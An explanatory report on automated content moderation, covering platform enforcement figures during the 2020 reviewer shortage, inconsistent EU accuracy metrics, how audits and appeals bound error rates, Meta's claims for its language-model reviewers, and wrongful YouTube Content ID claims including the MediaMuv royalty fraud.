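| Category | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
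| Instagram: child nudity and exploitation | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Instagram: hate speech | 0.8 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Facebook: child nudity and exploitation | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |

Excluding spam and fake accounts, the categories in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) add up to about 107 million actions on Facebook in the first quarter and 106 million in the second. Although the total hardly changed, its composition changed a lot. Hate speech removals more than doubled. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020), Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president for integrity, attributed this increase to better detection and to automation in more languages.

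Enforcement fell most sharply where the company depended on human reviewers. Actions against suicide and self-injury content fell by 79 percent on Instagram and from 1.7 million to 911,000 on Facebook. Actions against child exploitation halved on Instagram but rose on Facebook, so summaries describing a general collapse in the removal of child abuse material are wrong.

Rosen explains that reviewers in these categories also help improve the technology that finds identical and near-identical copies. When fewer people add files to the bank, fingerprint matching has less new material to look for, which may be why an apparently automatic system performed worse after the reviewers went home.

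The pandemic doesn't explain the whole decline, though. Facebook had acted on five million pieces of self-injury content in the last quarter of 2019, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. The biggest drop therefore came in the next quarter, and the reviewers were still at work for most of that quarter.

Some of the missing removals had also been counted in another category. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that the company had removed some self-injury posts in 2020 under its rule on violent and graphic content. Meta discovered this after regaining some review capacity in early September, and moved the posts to the right category. The posts had come down, but the software had applied the wrong rule and nobody had noticed for months.

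By the third quarter, both Instagram categories had returned to their earlier levels. Rosen (2020) wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that people were still prioritizing the most sensitive content even though review capacity remained reduced. The recovery is consistent with a shortage of reviewers having caused the earlier drop. But Meta also widened its ban on graphic self-injury content around that time, which would have raised the count by itself.

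#### Fewer appeals, fewer visible mistakes

Facebook often couldn't offer appeals during these months. Users could still say they disagreed with a decision, and the company reviewed many of these complaints. It didn't include them in its appeal statistics until 2022.

Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter of 2020. According to the digital rights group EFF, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts as terrorist content in the first quarter and restored 690, most of them after an appeal. In the second quarter it removed more than 380,000 and restored 70. It also removed roughly 480,000 items as child nudity or exploitation that quarter and restored 10.

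Instagram's record probably looked better because it had stopped offering appeals, so mistakes stayed in place when users had no effective way to contest them. Its software is very unlikely to have become nine times as accurate just as the reviewers left. YouTube put more resources into appeals, and its record looked worse.

Facebook, however, restored 533,000 items it had removed as terrorist content in the second quarter without any appeal, about 6 percent of the 8.7 million it had removed. In the first quarter, it had restored 199,200 in total, with or without an appeal. A platform can evidently find large numbers of its own mistakes when it looks for them. A single bad entry in a matching bank could account for that many restorations, but this is a guess.

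Facebook also couldn't calculate how often people saw violent content or nudity in the second quarter of 2020, because it had put removing harmful content ahead of some measurements. As a result, there is no figure for how much more of this content got through.

### Twitter protects accounts

On March 16, Twitter (2020) announced that it would use more automation and warned that the software would make mistakes because it lacked the staff's knowledge of context. It therefore promised not to suspend any account permanently "based solely on our automated enforcement systems". Software could still impose lighter penalties, much as it could under YouTube's rule on strikes.

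From January to June 2020, Twitter acted against 34 percent fewer accounts for abuse than in the previous six months, 35 percent fewer for hateful conduct and 49 percent fewer for encouraging suicide or self-harm. It blamed disruption from the pandemic for some of the changes in its figures. Action against child sexual exploitation, an area where Twitter had expanded its teams, rose by 68 percent.

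In the second half of the year, the number of accounts that Twitter acted against rose by 142 percent for abuse and by 77 percent for hateful conduct. Returning staff may not explain the increases, because Twitter described its operations as still severely affected. It had also introduced more precise machine learning and twice widened its rule on hateful conduct.

It is hard to check whether Twitter kept its promise. In its summaries for 2020, the company reported how many accounts it found proactively, but it didn't separate suspensions that a person approved from any that software imposed alone.

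### YouTube brings people back

In September 2020, Mohan said that YouTube was returning more decisions to human reviewers. He said machines could find potentially harmful videos but were often less good at deciding which to remove, especially for hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. YouTube had about 10,000 reviewers and didn't say how many had gone home or come back. The return was only partial. YouTube (2021) was still relying more on technology the following April because infections were rising.

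YouTube reported that 0.16 to 0.18 percent of views in the last quarter of 2020 went to videos that broke its rules, down 70 percent from 2017, according to TechRadar's *YouTube releases data on removal of rules-breaking videos*. This figure measures missed violations and doesn't cover wrongful removals, and comparing it with 2017 can't show what happened when reviewers returned.

From July to September 2022, only 11 percent of appeals succeeded, but that may have been because removals had fallen to about half their 2020 peak. YouTube's *Transparency Report*, as it stood in March 2025, gave figures for a quarter when removals were nearly back to the 2020 scale. It listed 9.46 million removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. The appeal success rate was 15 percent, and YouTube reinstated 0.8 percent of removed videos, a little over half the share in the spring of 2020. The share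 fell even though people appealed more often, contesting about 5 percent of removals compared with under 3 percent in 2020. Reviewers probably account for some of the improvement, but the software had also had several years to improve.

### What the experiment can prove

YouTube changed two things at once in 2020, which is the biggest problem with treating that year as a test of software against human reviewers. It lost reviewers, and it chose to remove content on uncertain flags when it could have raised the threshold for removal. The doubling of the reversal rate reflects both changes, and the published totals are not enough to separate their effects.

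The material changed too. Lockdown made Premieres, YouTube's scheduled video launches, so popular that YouTube had to limit some channels' use of them. On May 20 it added a rule against Covid-19 misinformation, so some second-quarter removals enforced a rule that hadn't existed in the first quarter. The people appealing may also have been different, because creators who lost a video but received no strike had less reason to appeal. That would make the reinstatement figures understate the mistakes. Reviewers may also have been more willing to overturn a machine's decision than a colleague's.

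Some of the 11.4 million removed videos still went to a reviewer, and YouTube didn't publish how many were removed by software alone. The newer EU reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined separate out items that platforms processed solely by automated means, so a similar episode today would be easier to study, at least where the companies' labels are reliable.

The 2020 error rates also can't be applied to 2026. Claire Wardle, who co-founded the anti-misinformation group First Draft, told the Financial Times that AI was "a very long way" from making sense of a three-hour rambling conspiracy video. That was a fair judgement of the classifiers of the time, but current language models can follow such a video. Meta reports that its new systems make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, and evidence from 2020 can't refute that claim.

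Even good software will remove too much if it was tuned to find cases for reviewers and a company makes its flags final without changing the threshold. YouTube's statement that people cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter is enough to establish this, whatever else changed in spring 2020. The same applies to a language model that takes over a review queue, unless the model is good enough to clear the harmless cases itself.

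The Facebook and Instagram figures are evidence that reviewers did more than decide individual cases. They also supplied examples for the matching software, handled appeals and caught posts filed under the wrong rule. A company that compares only the accuracy of individual decisions could replace its reviewers with a more accurate system and still lose that other work. Facebook could recover some of it within months in 2020 because its reviewers were still available. Meta now plans to rely less on the vendors that employ its reviewers.

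## How often are automated decisions wrong, and how would anyone know?

Between 0.2 and 14 percent of what platforms' software removed in the EU in the second half of 2025 broke no rule, according to the platforms' own figures. The common EU template has fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a post alone. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures. The last column of the table is 1 minus the precision.

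| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Wrongful share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 4% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 3% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 4% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 6% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 2.4% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | 0.2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 13.7% |
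| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 3.7% |

Nobody should rank the platforms by this table. The companies calculated the figures themselves, and they evidently didn't all calculate the same things.

### How accuracy hides mistakes

Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 even though its software missed 48 percent of violations. Both figures can be true because nearly all posts are harmless. Suppose that users publish 100,000 posts, 600 of which break the rules (both numbers are invented), and that the software has exactly the precision and recall that Facebook reported. It would miss 288 violations, which would lower its accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points.

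| | Broke the rules | Did not break the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 312 | 13 | 325 |
| Left up | 288 | 99,387 | 99,675 |
| Total | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

The software correctly removed 312 posts and correctly left up 99,387, so its accuracy is 0.997, which rounds to 1.00. The 288 violations it missed barely lower this figure because so many of the posts were harmless. Software that never removed anything would have an accuracy of 0.994.

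Accuracy is just as poor a measure of wrongful removals. If the software removed 150 harmless posts instead of 13, nearly a third of its removals would be wrong, but its accuracy would still round to 1.00.

YouTube's figures for user content are an extreme case. It reported an accuracy of 0.9892 and a recall of 0.0015. Its figures imply that about 1.1 percent of the items counted broke the rules and that the software missed 9,985 of every 10,000 violations. Software that did nothing would have had the same accuracy. Such a low recall is hard to reconcile with the extensive automation YouTube described in the same report, so an unusual definition of recall seems more likely than software that missed nearly every violation.

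Meta reported that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram worldwide was wrong in the third quarter of 2025, and that these mistakes affected less than one in 1,000 of all posts. The second figure is much smaller mainly because Meta removed less than 1 percent of posts. The first figure is the one that matters to someone whose post was removed.

### Figures that don't fit together

Snapchat reported an accuracy of 0.84, a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, but under the usual definitions these figures can't all describe the same decisions. With a recall of 0.95, the software catches 95 of every 100 violations. With a precision of 0.94, it also removes about six harmless posts. It is therefore right about 95 of these 106 posts, an accuracy of about 0.90, and counting the harmless posts it leaves up would only raise that figure.

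The same arithmetic gives TikTok a minimum accuracy of 0.917, and TikTok reported 0.918. It must therefore have left nearly all harmless videos out of the calculation, although more than 99 percent of uploads stay up. Its recall apparently covers only the violations that TikTok found, so violations that everyone missed can't lower the figure. Its precision matches the 97.6 percent of automated decisions that TikTok later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

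TikTok (2025) had announced an accuracy of 99.2 percent for the first half of 2025. If the company had measured the same thing both times, its error rate would have risen tenfold in six months. It is much more likely that the company changed its definition.

The EU's DSA requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, and the reporting template adds precision and recall, along with a description of the method. Neither defines accuracy. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that a platform could count every decision that users haven't successfully contested as accurate. It could then raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals. A platform could also recheck a sample of its removals, which costs more but gives an error rate that doesn't depend on which users complain. The wording also allows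 a purely qualitative description, which outsiders couldn't test.

The template asks for these figures in each of the EU's 24 official languages, because software that works well in English may work badly in Latvian. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which is a poor substitute in places such as Belgium, where people speak several languages. Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's figures in one place as covering 22 languages and in another as organised by country. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of posts and that some posts contain no language.

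### Checking a sample

The standard way to measure precision is an audit, in which people re-examine a random sample of decisions. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples content it has acted on and has people label each item as violating or not under its own policies. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The share of correct removals in the sample is the estimate for all removals, with a margin of error.

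The margin of error depends on the size of the sample. If 91 percent of removals are correct, an estimate from a random sample of 1,000 will usually be within about 2 percentage points of that figure. An estimate from a sample of 50 can be off by 8 points, which is a serious problem for a small language or a rarely used rule.

Recall is harder to audit because the missed violations are scattered among the posts that stayed up. In the example above, a random sample of 10,000 of those posts would include only about 29 violations. Even if the auditors judged every post correctly, sampling error could put the recall estimate anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.63. Facebook's 0.52 may rest on a much larger or better-designed sample, but a recall figure published without a margin of error deserves less trust than a precision figure.

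A bigger sample can't fix a mistake that the auditors share with the software. Suppose a platform's hate speech rule exempts satire, but its training material defines satire so narrowly that most parody accounts don't qualify. The software removes the parodies, and auditors who learned from the same material mark the removals as correct, so the platform's precision looks excellent. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, write that across the industry, the people who produce these figures share "a rulebook, a training pipeline and tooling" with the system they are measuring.

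In March 2026, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure how much violating content people see. This could allow far larger samples. It could also mean that when one language model misses a violating post, a similar model used to check the results misses it too.

Meta's worldwide precision on Facebook was about 91 percent in mid-2026, below the 96 percent it reported to the EU for late 2025. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that Europeans get better moderation, because the two figures cover different decisions. The worldwide audit includes decisions by human reviewers as well as software, while the EU figure is for automated removals, many of which are easy spam cases. Meta also acknowledges that its audit covers most but not all enforcement actions.

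A short failure can barely change the results of even a sound audit. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called "a very brief period", without giving its length. If wrongful removals doubled for one week in a 13-week quarter, a precision of 90 percent would fall only to 89.3 percent, despite the serious harm to people affected that week.

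### What appeals can prove

Appeals are independent of the audit because users choose which decisions to contest, but that choice also makes appeals a weak measure of how often decisions are wrong. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, receives 50 appeals and grants 25, the 950 removals that nobody contested could be almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

If the platform was correct to grant the 25 successful appeals, at least 25 of the 1,000 removals were wrong. Appeals can therefore give a minimum for the error rate, but not an estimate of it. Agarwal and colleagues build their paper on this observation.

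Nobody knows how many automated removals are wrong in a defined group, such as all removals under one rule in one language during March. But if every reversal after an appeal corrected a real mistake, the number of wrongful removals in the group is at least the number that the platform reversed.

Some reversals don't correct a mistake. A reviewer may wrongly grant an appeal, or restore a harmless-looking post out of goodwill. If e is the share of reversals like these, then

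F ≥ (1 − e)R.

Dividing both sides by D gives a minimum for the wrongful share of removals:

F/D ≥ (1 − e)R/D.

Suppose the platform declared in advance an error budget b, the largest share of removals it would accept being wrong. If (1 − e)R/D is greater than b, the platform has exceeded its budget.

In the paper's illustration, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000 of them, against a budget of 3 percent. If all the reversals were real corrections, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong. To rescue its target, the platform would have to argue that many of the reversals were not. The break-even value of e is the one that makes the minimum equal to the budget:

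(1 − e) × 0.047 = 0.03, so e = 1 − 0.03/0.047 = 36.2 percent.

The platform would therefore have to argue that it was wrong to grant more than a third of its successful appeals, which would itself suggest poor quality control.

The minimum holds no matter who appeals, though it is less useful when fewer people do, because R is smaller. It also holds before every appeal has arrived, so nobody has to wait for the rest. A budget of 3 percent allows 30,000 mistakes, so a platform that will eventually reverse 47,000 decisions exceeds the budget after about 64 percent of those reversals. A platform that will reverse 150,000 exceeds it after 20 percent.

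#### When the method fails

The method requires that every reversal in R belong to a removal in D and that each removal count only once. A platform that divides its June reversals by its June removals breaks the first condition, because some of those reversals concern posts it removed in May. A platform may also mistakenly count mass restorations after a software fault. Agarwal and colleagues think such mismatches are the most likely explanation whenever the method appears to show a broken target, so a platform should check for them first.

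In the paper's terms, a reversal on appeal corrects a mistake only if the reviewer also judged the same evidence under the same rule and standard. If a user explains on appeal that a photograph was for a doctor, the reviewer has new information, and the original decision may have been reasonable without it. That reversal doesn't count, though the user might still consider the original decision a mistake. The strict definition is reasonable for testing software against its instructions, but it leaves out mistakes that happen because the software never had the context.

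A low count of reversals does not prove that a platform makes few mistakes. The easiest way to reduce R is to reject more appeals, and a platform that offers no appeals will have no reversals, like Instagram in the second quarter of 2020. If users can appeal only 2 percent of removals, reversals cannot exceed a 3 percent budget, even if every appeal succeeds. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to label such a result "uninformative" rather than present it as a clean record.

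User reports offer a similar check on recall. If a platform leaves a post up, receives a report and then removes the post under the same rule and standard, it has admitted that it missed a violation. Suppose it made 1,000,000 removals and admitted 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, its recall was at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000, or 87.7 percent. This limit holds only if the million includes every violation the platform removed in that area, by whatever route. Otherwise, recall would look worse than it was.

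#### The missing target

The biggest practical obstacle is that the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to declare beforehand how accurate their automated systems should be. Platforms must disclose how accurate the systems were, but there may be no stated target to compare those figures with.

One objection to requiring targets is that companies would choose lenient ones. Agarwal and colleagues suggest making each company publish the target it uses internally and explain any changes. That would help, though outsiders would have trouble confirming that the published target matched the internal one. Agarwal and colleagues also accept that separate targets for every rule, language and product would be burdensome to report, and they would limit targets to areas with enough removals for the check to work.

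Comparing reversals with the platform's own audit can expose a faulty audit. If the audit finds that at most 2 percent of removals were wrong, but the platform has reversed 3 percent and those reversals are real corrections, then the true error rate is at least 3 percent and the audit is wrong. But if moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the two figures will never conflict, however bad moderation becomes. Only a target fixed in advance can expose that kind of decline.

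TikTok's public figures illustrate how two measures of error might conflict. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.95 million, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. For the fourth quarter, Business Cafe reported 175.3 million removals and 8.36 million reinstatements. Reinstatements over the half-year equalled about 4.6 percent of removals, but the precision TikTok reported to the EU implies that only 2.4 percent of automated removals were wrong. If both percentages covered the same removals, TikTok would have to have reinstated nearly half of the restored videos for reasons other than correcting mistakes.

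The figures don't cover the same removals, so they don't prove that TikTok's precision is inflated. The worldwide count includes decisions by people and leaves out comments and ads, and TikTok removed some of the reinstated videos before July. But TikTok could resolve the question by publishing how many of its automated EU removals it later reversed.

Agarwal and colleagues offer theory and an evaluation plan, but no data from Meta or anyone else. They concede that their method would be of little use if reversals are far below any reasonable budget. Any large platform could test this with data it already has, namely one set of past decisions and the appeals against them.

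### Are Meta's models better than its reviewers?

Meta's main evidence for replacing reviewers is that its language models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. The Financial Times reported both figures in June 2026, and according to The Decoder, they came from internal tests since March. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reported that Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts repeated them in July after the New York Times asked about wrongly closed accounts. Meta was still citing them in November.

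The claim is plausible because reviewers work quickly, get tired and disagree with each other, and current language models are good at applying long written instructions. In a test that Meta reported in late 2025, a model was better than the company's existing combination of software and reviewers at spotting scammers who impersonated celebrities.

The effect of the 13 percent reduction in mistakes on users depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose reviewers face 1,500 violations, correctly remove 900 and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. Models that find 10 percent more violations would correctly remove 990. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would wrongly remove 87 posts, and the share of removals that are correct would rise from 90 to about 92 percent.

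But "mistakes" could also include missed violations. In that case the reviewers missed 600 violations and wrongly removed 100 harmless posts, for a total of 700 mistakes. The models would miss 510 violations, so they could wrongly remove 99 harmless posts and still make 13 percent fewer mistakes in total. Meta could truthfully announce the same two figures even if the models wrongly removed only one fewer harmless post than the reviewers did.

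Meta hasn't published the error rates from which it calculated the 13 percent, or said how many posts and which languages and rules the tests covered. It is also unclear whether it tested Google's Gemini, its own Muse Spark, or both. In its March announcement, Meta said that it compares each model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and that models must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", which it doesn't specify. If the 13 percent comes from tests of this kind, experienced reviewers supplied the correct answers, and the models were presumably outperforming ordinary reviewers. That would be a sensible design, though it has the usual weakness of an audit by insiders.

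The average must combine very different results. Meta wrote that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60 percent. If those tests were comparable to the later ones, the models must have improved on people by much less than 13 percent elsewhere, and in some areas they may have done worse. An overall improvement would then be a good argument for using the models only in the areas where they outperform people.

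The staff complaint that the models still remove or hide harmless posts is consistent with the company's claim, because a system can make many mistakes and still make fewer than people do. A more serious objection, reported by heise and rejected by Meta, is that the company lacks adequate ways to measure the models' performance. If the measurements are poor, the 13 percent figure is unreliable.

Press reports of wrongful bans don't settle the matter either. Roberts said Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. If so, those bans are evidence against the automation Meta has used for years, but provide little evidence about the language models.

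Meta's published precision is slightly better evidence in the company's favour. It held steady on Facebook and rose on Instagram between late 2025 and mid-2026, by which time models were handling about half of the review requests. A wave of obvious wrongful removals should have lowered it. But it would not reveal mistakes that both the models and the auditors make, or a problem confined to a small group of users.

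### Who the mistakes fall on

A platform's precision can be high worldwide but very low in one language. Suppose 98 percent of a platform's removals are in languages where its precision is 92 percent, and the other 2 percent are in a language where it is 42 percent. The overall precision is 91 percent, the same as Facebook's, though most removals in the low-precision language are wrong. These numbers are invented, but Meta's worldwide figure doesn't rule out such a case.

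Meta's newer systems cover far more languages than the old ones did, but coverage only means that a system can process a language. Wider coverage may still be a large improvement for speakers of languages that had no working classifier, and the Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* lists better moderation in such languages among the likely benefits. Employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance badly outside English, but this criticism is about quality, so they and Meta could both be right.

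The EU's language figures would show some of these differences if every platform supplied them properly. They would still miss many people, because the template covers only the EU's official languages and leaves out others that are widely spoken there, such as Arabic and Russian. It also doesn't separate dialects, so a platform would report one figure for German even if its classifier worked well on standard German and badly on Swiss or Austrian slang.

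Automated moderation can make more mistakes on some groups' speech than on others'. In Chance and Chang's audit of mostly older models, the software did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. The result identifies a group of users whose ordinary speech is especially likely to be misclassified, and whose posts are too small a share of the total to change a platform's average error rate much. It does not measure Meta's current error rate.

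Appeals may not reveal mistaken removals. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their method gives less protection to people who appeal less, and that nobody should use it as evidence that a system treats groups equally. A user who can't read the notice, or who has already lost several appeals, may not contest a removal. The platform's records would then contain few reversals for the people it treats worst.

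To find unequal error rates, auditors would need to sample removals separately by language and dialect, and employ judges who know how people in each community speak. The Oversight Board has called for more assessment of Meta's new models, publication of the findings and independent oversight of the transition. In October 2026, its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) also announced the Board's own study, which is meant to produce guidance for the whole industry.

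## Why do copyright matching systems claim videos they should not?

Copyright matching enforces the rights of people outside the platform. YouTube's Content ID compares every upload with files that record labels, film studios and other rights holders supplied. If part of the upload matches, the system claims the video and applies the action the rights holder chose in advance. It made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, nearly seven million a day, most of them without a person looking at the video first.

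A claim is wrongful if the claimant doesn't own the material or the uploader had a legal right to use it. Software that compares files can't determine whether either is true, and YouTube mostly declines to decide these questions itself.

### How a claim works

Only 7,626 rights holders had access to YouTube's Content ID in 2025, and 4,454 used it, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. YouTube requires rights holders with access to own exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that users upload often. They supply reference files, which the software turns into fingerprints. These work for audio and video roughly as perceptual hashes do for photographs.

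Music is more complicated because a song involves two rights, one in the composition and one in each recording. FUGA's *YouTube Claiming Terminology Glossary*, written for the music distributor's clients, explains that a claim on a recording needs an exact match with the reference file. Rights in a composition also extend to cover versions, live performances and remixes, so to enforce them the software has to recognise a melody when somebody else plays it.

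YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* lists three actions a rights holder can choose: block the video, monetise it by running ads, or track how many people watch it. The choice can vary by country, so a video might earn money for a label in Canada and be unavailable in Germany. If the owner of the recording wants to monetise and the owner of the composition wants to block, YouTube applies the stricter policy, according to its *Content ID for music partners*.

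Rights holders chose to monetise over 90 percent of claims in 2025, so after a typical wrongful claim the video stays up and somebody else gets some or all of the ad money. This is milder than a wrongful removal, and a claim by itself adds no strike to the channel. However, YouTube blocks any Short (a short vertical video) of one to three minutes that has an active claim, even if the rights holder only wanted to count its views.

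### Contesting a claim

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it, but the dispute goes to the claimant. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, this is because YouTube doesn't know who has licensed what and can't determine which uses qualify for an exception to copyright.

| Step | Claimant's deadline | What the claimant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | 30 days | Release the claim, let it expire, reinstate it, or request removal of the video |
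| Appeal | 7 days | Release the claim or request removal |
| Counter notification | Set by the legal process | File a lawsuit, or YouTube restores the video |

A removal request is a formal legal step. If it is valid, YouTube takes the video down and puts a copyright strike on the channel. The claimant can send one at any point in the process, so even a first dispute carries some risk. The uploader can answer with a counter notification, a legal request to put the video back.

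The claimant can reject the first dispute with almost no effort or risk. If the uploader appeals, the claimant has to make a formal legal request to keep the claim, and if the uploader then files a counter notification, the claimant has to sue. This process sensibly discourages careless claims, but only when the uploader keeps contesting them.

If the claim blocks the video, the uploader can skip the dispute and appeal right away, as YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* explains. This shortens the wait for an answer from 30 days to seven, but a strike could also come sooner.

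#### Who gets the money in the meantime

While a dispute is open, YouTube keeps running ads if both sides want to earn from the video, and it holds the revenue until one side wins. It holds revenue from the first day of the claim only if the uploader disputes within five days. If the uploader takes longer, YouTube pays the claimant the money held so far and starts holding revenue again only when the uploader files a dispute, according to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*.

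Many videos get most of their views early, so a creator who takes a week to learn what fair use means can win a dispute and still lose most of the money. Suppose a video earns $100 a day for its first ten days and $5 a day afterwards, and the claim arrives on the first day. If the creator disputes the claim on day 4, YouTube holds all the revenue. If she disputes it on day 11, the first $1,000 has already gone to the claimant, and she can only contest the remaining $5 a day.

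The system was worse before YouTube announced in 2016 that it would hold revenue. YouTube acknowledged at the time how frustrating a wrong claim was while a video was collecting views in its first few days.

### Wrong matches

Copyright matching systems can mistake a musician's own recording of a classical piece for a label's recording. Bach's music is in the public domain, so nobody owns it, and a label could object only to a copy of its own recording. But a pianist who records a Bach prelude at home plays the same notes as the label's pianist, so the two recordings sound very similar. Berkowitz (2022) writes in *Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots* that the algorithms aren't designed to distinguish a label's recording from one that a freelance musician has shared.

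Composition rights make matching harder. A rights holder can only give YouTube a recording of someone performing a melody, not the melody itself. Stefan Bechtold, a law professor at ETH Zurich, confirmed this in reply to an audience member at a conference in August 2025. According to notes by the copyright scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2025), in *IPSC*, he said the fingerprint is meant to capture the composition underneath the performance, but he questioned whether it can. A looser fingerprint would catch more unlicensed covers of pop songs but also mistake more performances of Bach for one another.

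Shared audio can cause false matches too. If two producers buy the same drum loop and one of them registers a finished track, the other's song may match it. YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* therefore bars production loops, sound effects, karaoke recordings and sound-alikes from use as references. A person must review matches with music from "royalty free" libraries, which companies license for use in many films and games, before they become claims. These are good rules, but they depend on rights holders knowing and disclosing what is in their own files.

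### Right matches with the wrong owner

Often the software correctly finds that two files contain the same material, and the mistake is in the record of who owns it.

A broadcaster that registers a programme containing someone else's footage can end up claiming every other copy of that footage if it forgets to exclude the segment from matching. NASA's videos, for example, are in the public domain because the US government made them. *Takedowns Over Classical Composers Highlight Problems of Automated Content Filtering* (Cox, 2018) recounts that news channels broadcast NASA footage and then registered their own programmes as references, and Content ID flagged NASA's video as if it belonged to the channels. YouTube's *Best practices for references* tells rights holders to exclude such segments.

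After The Tonight Show featured the virtual reality game Beat Saber, the show's reference file produced claims on videos that players had posted before the broadcast. Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Filters Suck* (2019) counted hundreds of these takedowns and complained that the system had the order of events backwards. Neither the game's developers nor the broadcaster had meant to target the players. Upload dates would have been useful evidence here, but they can't settle every case, because people also upload pirated films before the studio registers them.

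Matching systems can also claim videos that use works no longer under copyright. A work's fingerprint doesn't change when its copyright expires, so somebody has to update the ownership record. The song "Yes! We Have No Bananas" dates from 1923 and entered the public domain in the United States at the start of 2019. That November, Techdirt's *Universal Music Claims Copyright Over Newly Public Domain* (2019) reported that Universal was still claiming it.

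Copyright expires at different times in different countries. Some compositions are out of copyright in the US, where older works have a term of 95 years, but still protected in the EU. A claim on such a work should apply in the EU but not in the US, and Content ID can do this because ownership data and policies are set separately for each territory. But when Bechtold and his co-authors uploaded such works, Tushnet reports, YouTube flagged them worldwide in 60 percent of cases, in effect applying the longer European term to Americans as well.

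Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a mistaken claim came from a bad match or a bad ownership record. In 2018 a German music professor named Kaiser posted a video about his project of sharing recordings whose copyright had expired, and within three minutes he received a claim over a performance first published in 1962. He won the dispute quickly, then opened a second account to test the system and received more claims for music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads (Updated)*. A label might have registered a reissue of the same old recording, or the software might have confused the old recording with a newer one. Better fingerprints would fix only the second problem.

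### Lawful uses of protected material

A video can correctly match a copyrighted work even when its use of that work is legal. For example, a film critic might show 15 seconds of a scene to explain why the lighting doesn't work, and a pirate might upload the same 15 seconds with nothing added. Content ID can correctly match both clips to the studio's file, and the studio owns the scene in both cases, but the critic's use is probably legal.

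In the United States, a critic who uses a clip would rely on fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for the original. A fingerprint can measure the amount used but contains almost no information about the other three factors. European countries have more specific exceptions for purposes such as quotation, criticism and parody, which also depend on how the uploader used the clip. According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), filters are supposed to allow for both kinds of exception but often fail to.

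A minimum length for claimed material prevents a few wrongful claims. FUGA tells its clients that every claim must cover at least ten seconds, which protects very short quotations. The rule does not protect a critic who quotes a longer passage, and a minimum long enough to protect every critic would also let people post whole songs in pieces.

Matching systems can also claim videos that use licensed music. A wedding videographer may have paid for the song in a video, but Content ID has no access to the receipt in her email. A language model could probably recognise many reviews and parodies, but it wouldn't have the receipt either. Some check with the people involved is therefore unavoidable, either before the claim or after it, and YouTube does it after.

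### Claiming other people's songs

From 2016, Jose Teran and Webster Batista Fernandez, two men in the United States, used Content ID to collect royalties on music that wasn't theirs. They set up a company called MediaMuv, looked for Latin music that nobody was yet monetising on YouTube, and claimed to own it. TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* explains that MediaMuv wasn't a member of Content ID itself but worked through an approved third party that was.

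A grand jury in Arizona indicted Teran and Batista on 30 counts in November 2021, and both pleaded guilty. Teran admitted that they had falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs. They received about $23.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023). Teran was sentenced to 70 months in prison and Batista, who had reportedly started the scheme, to 46 months.

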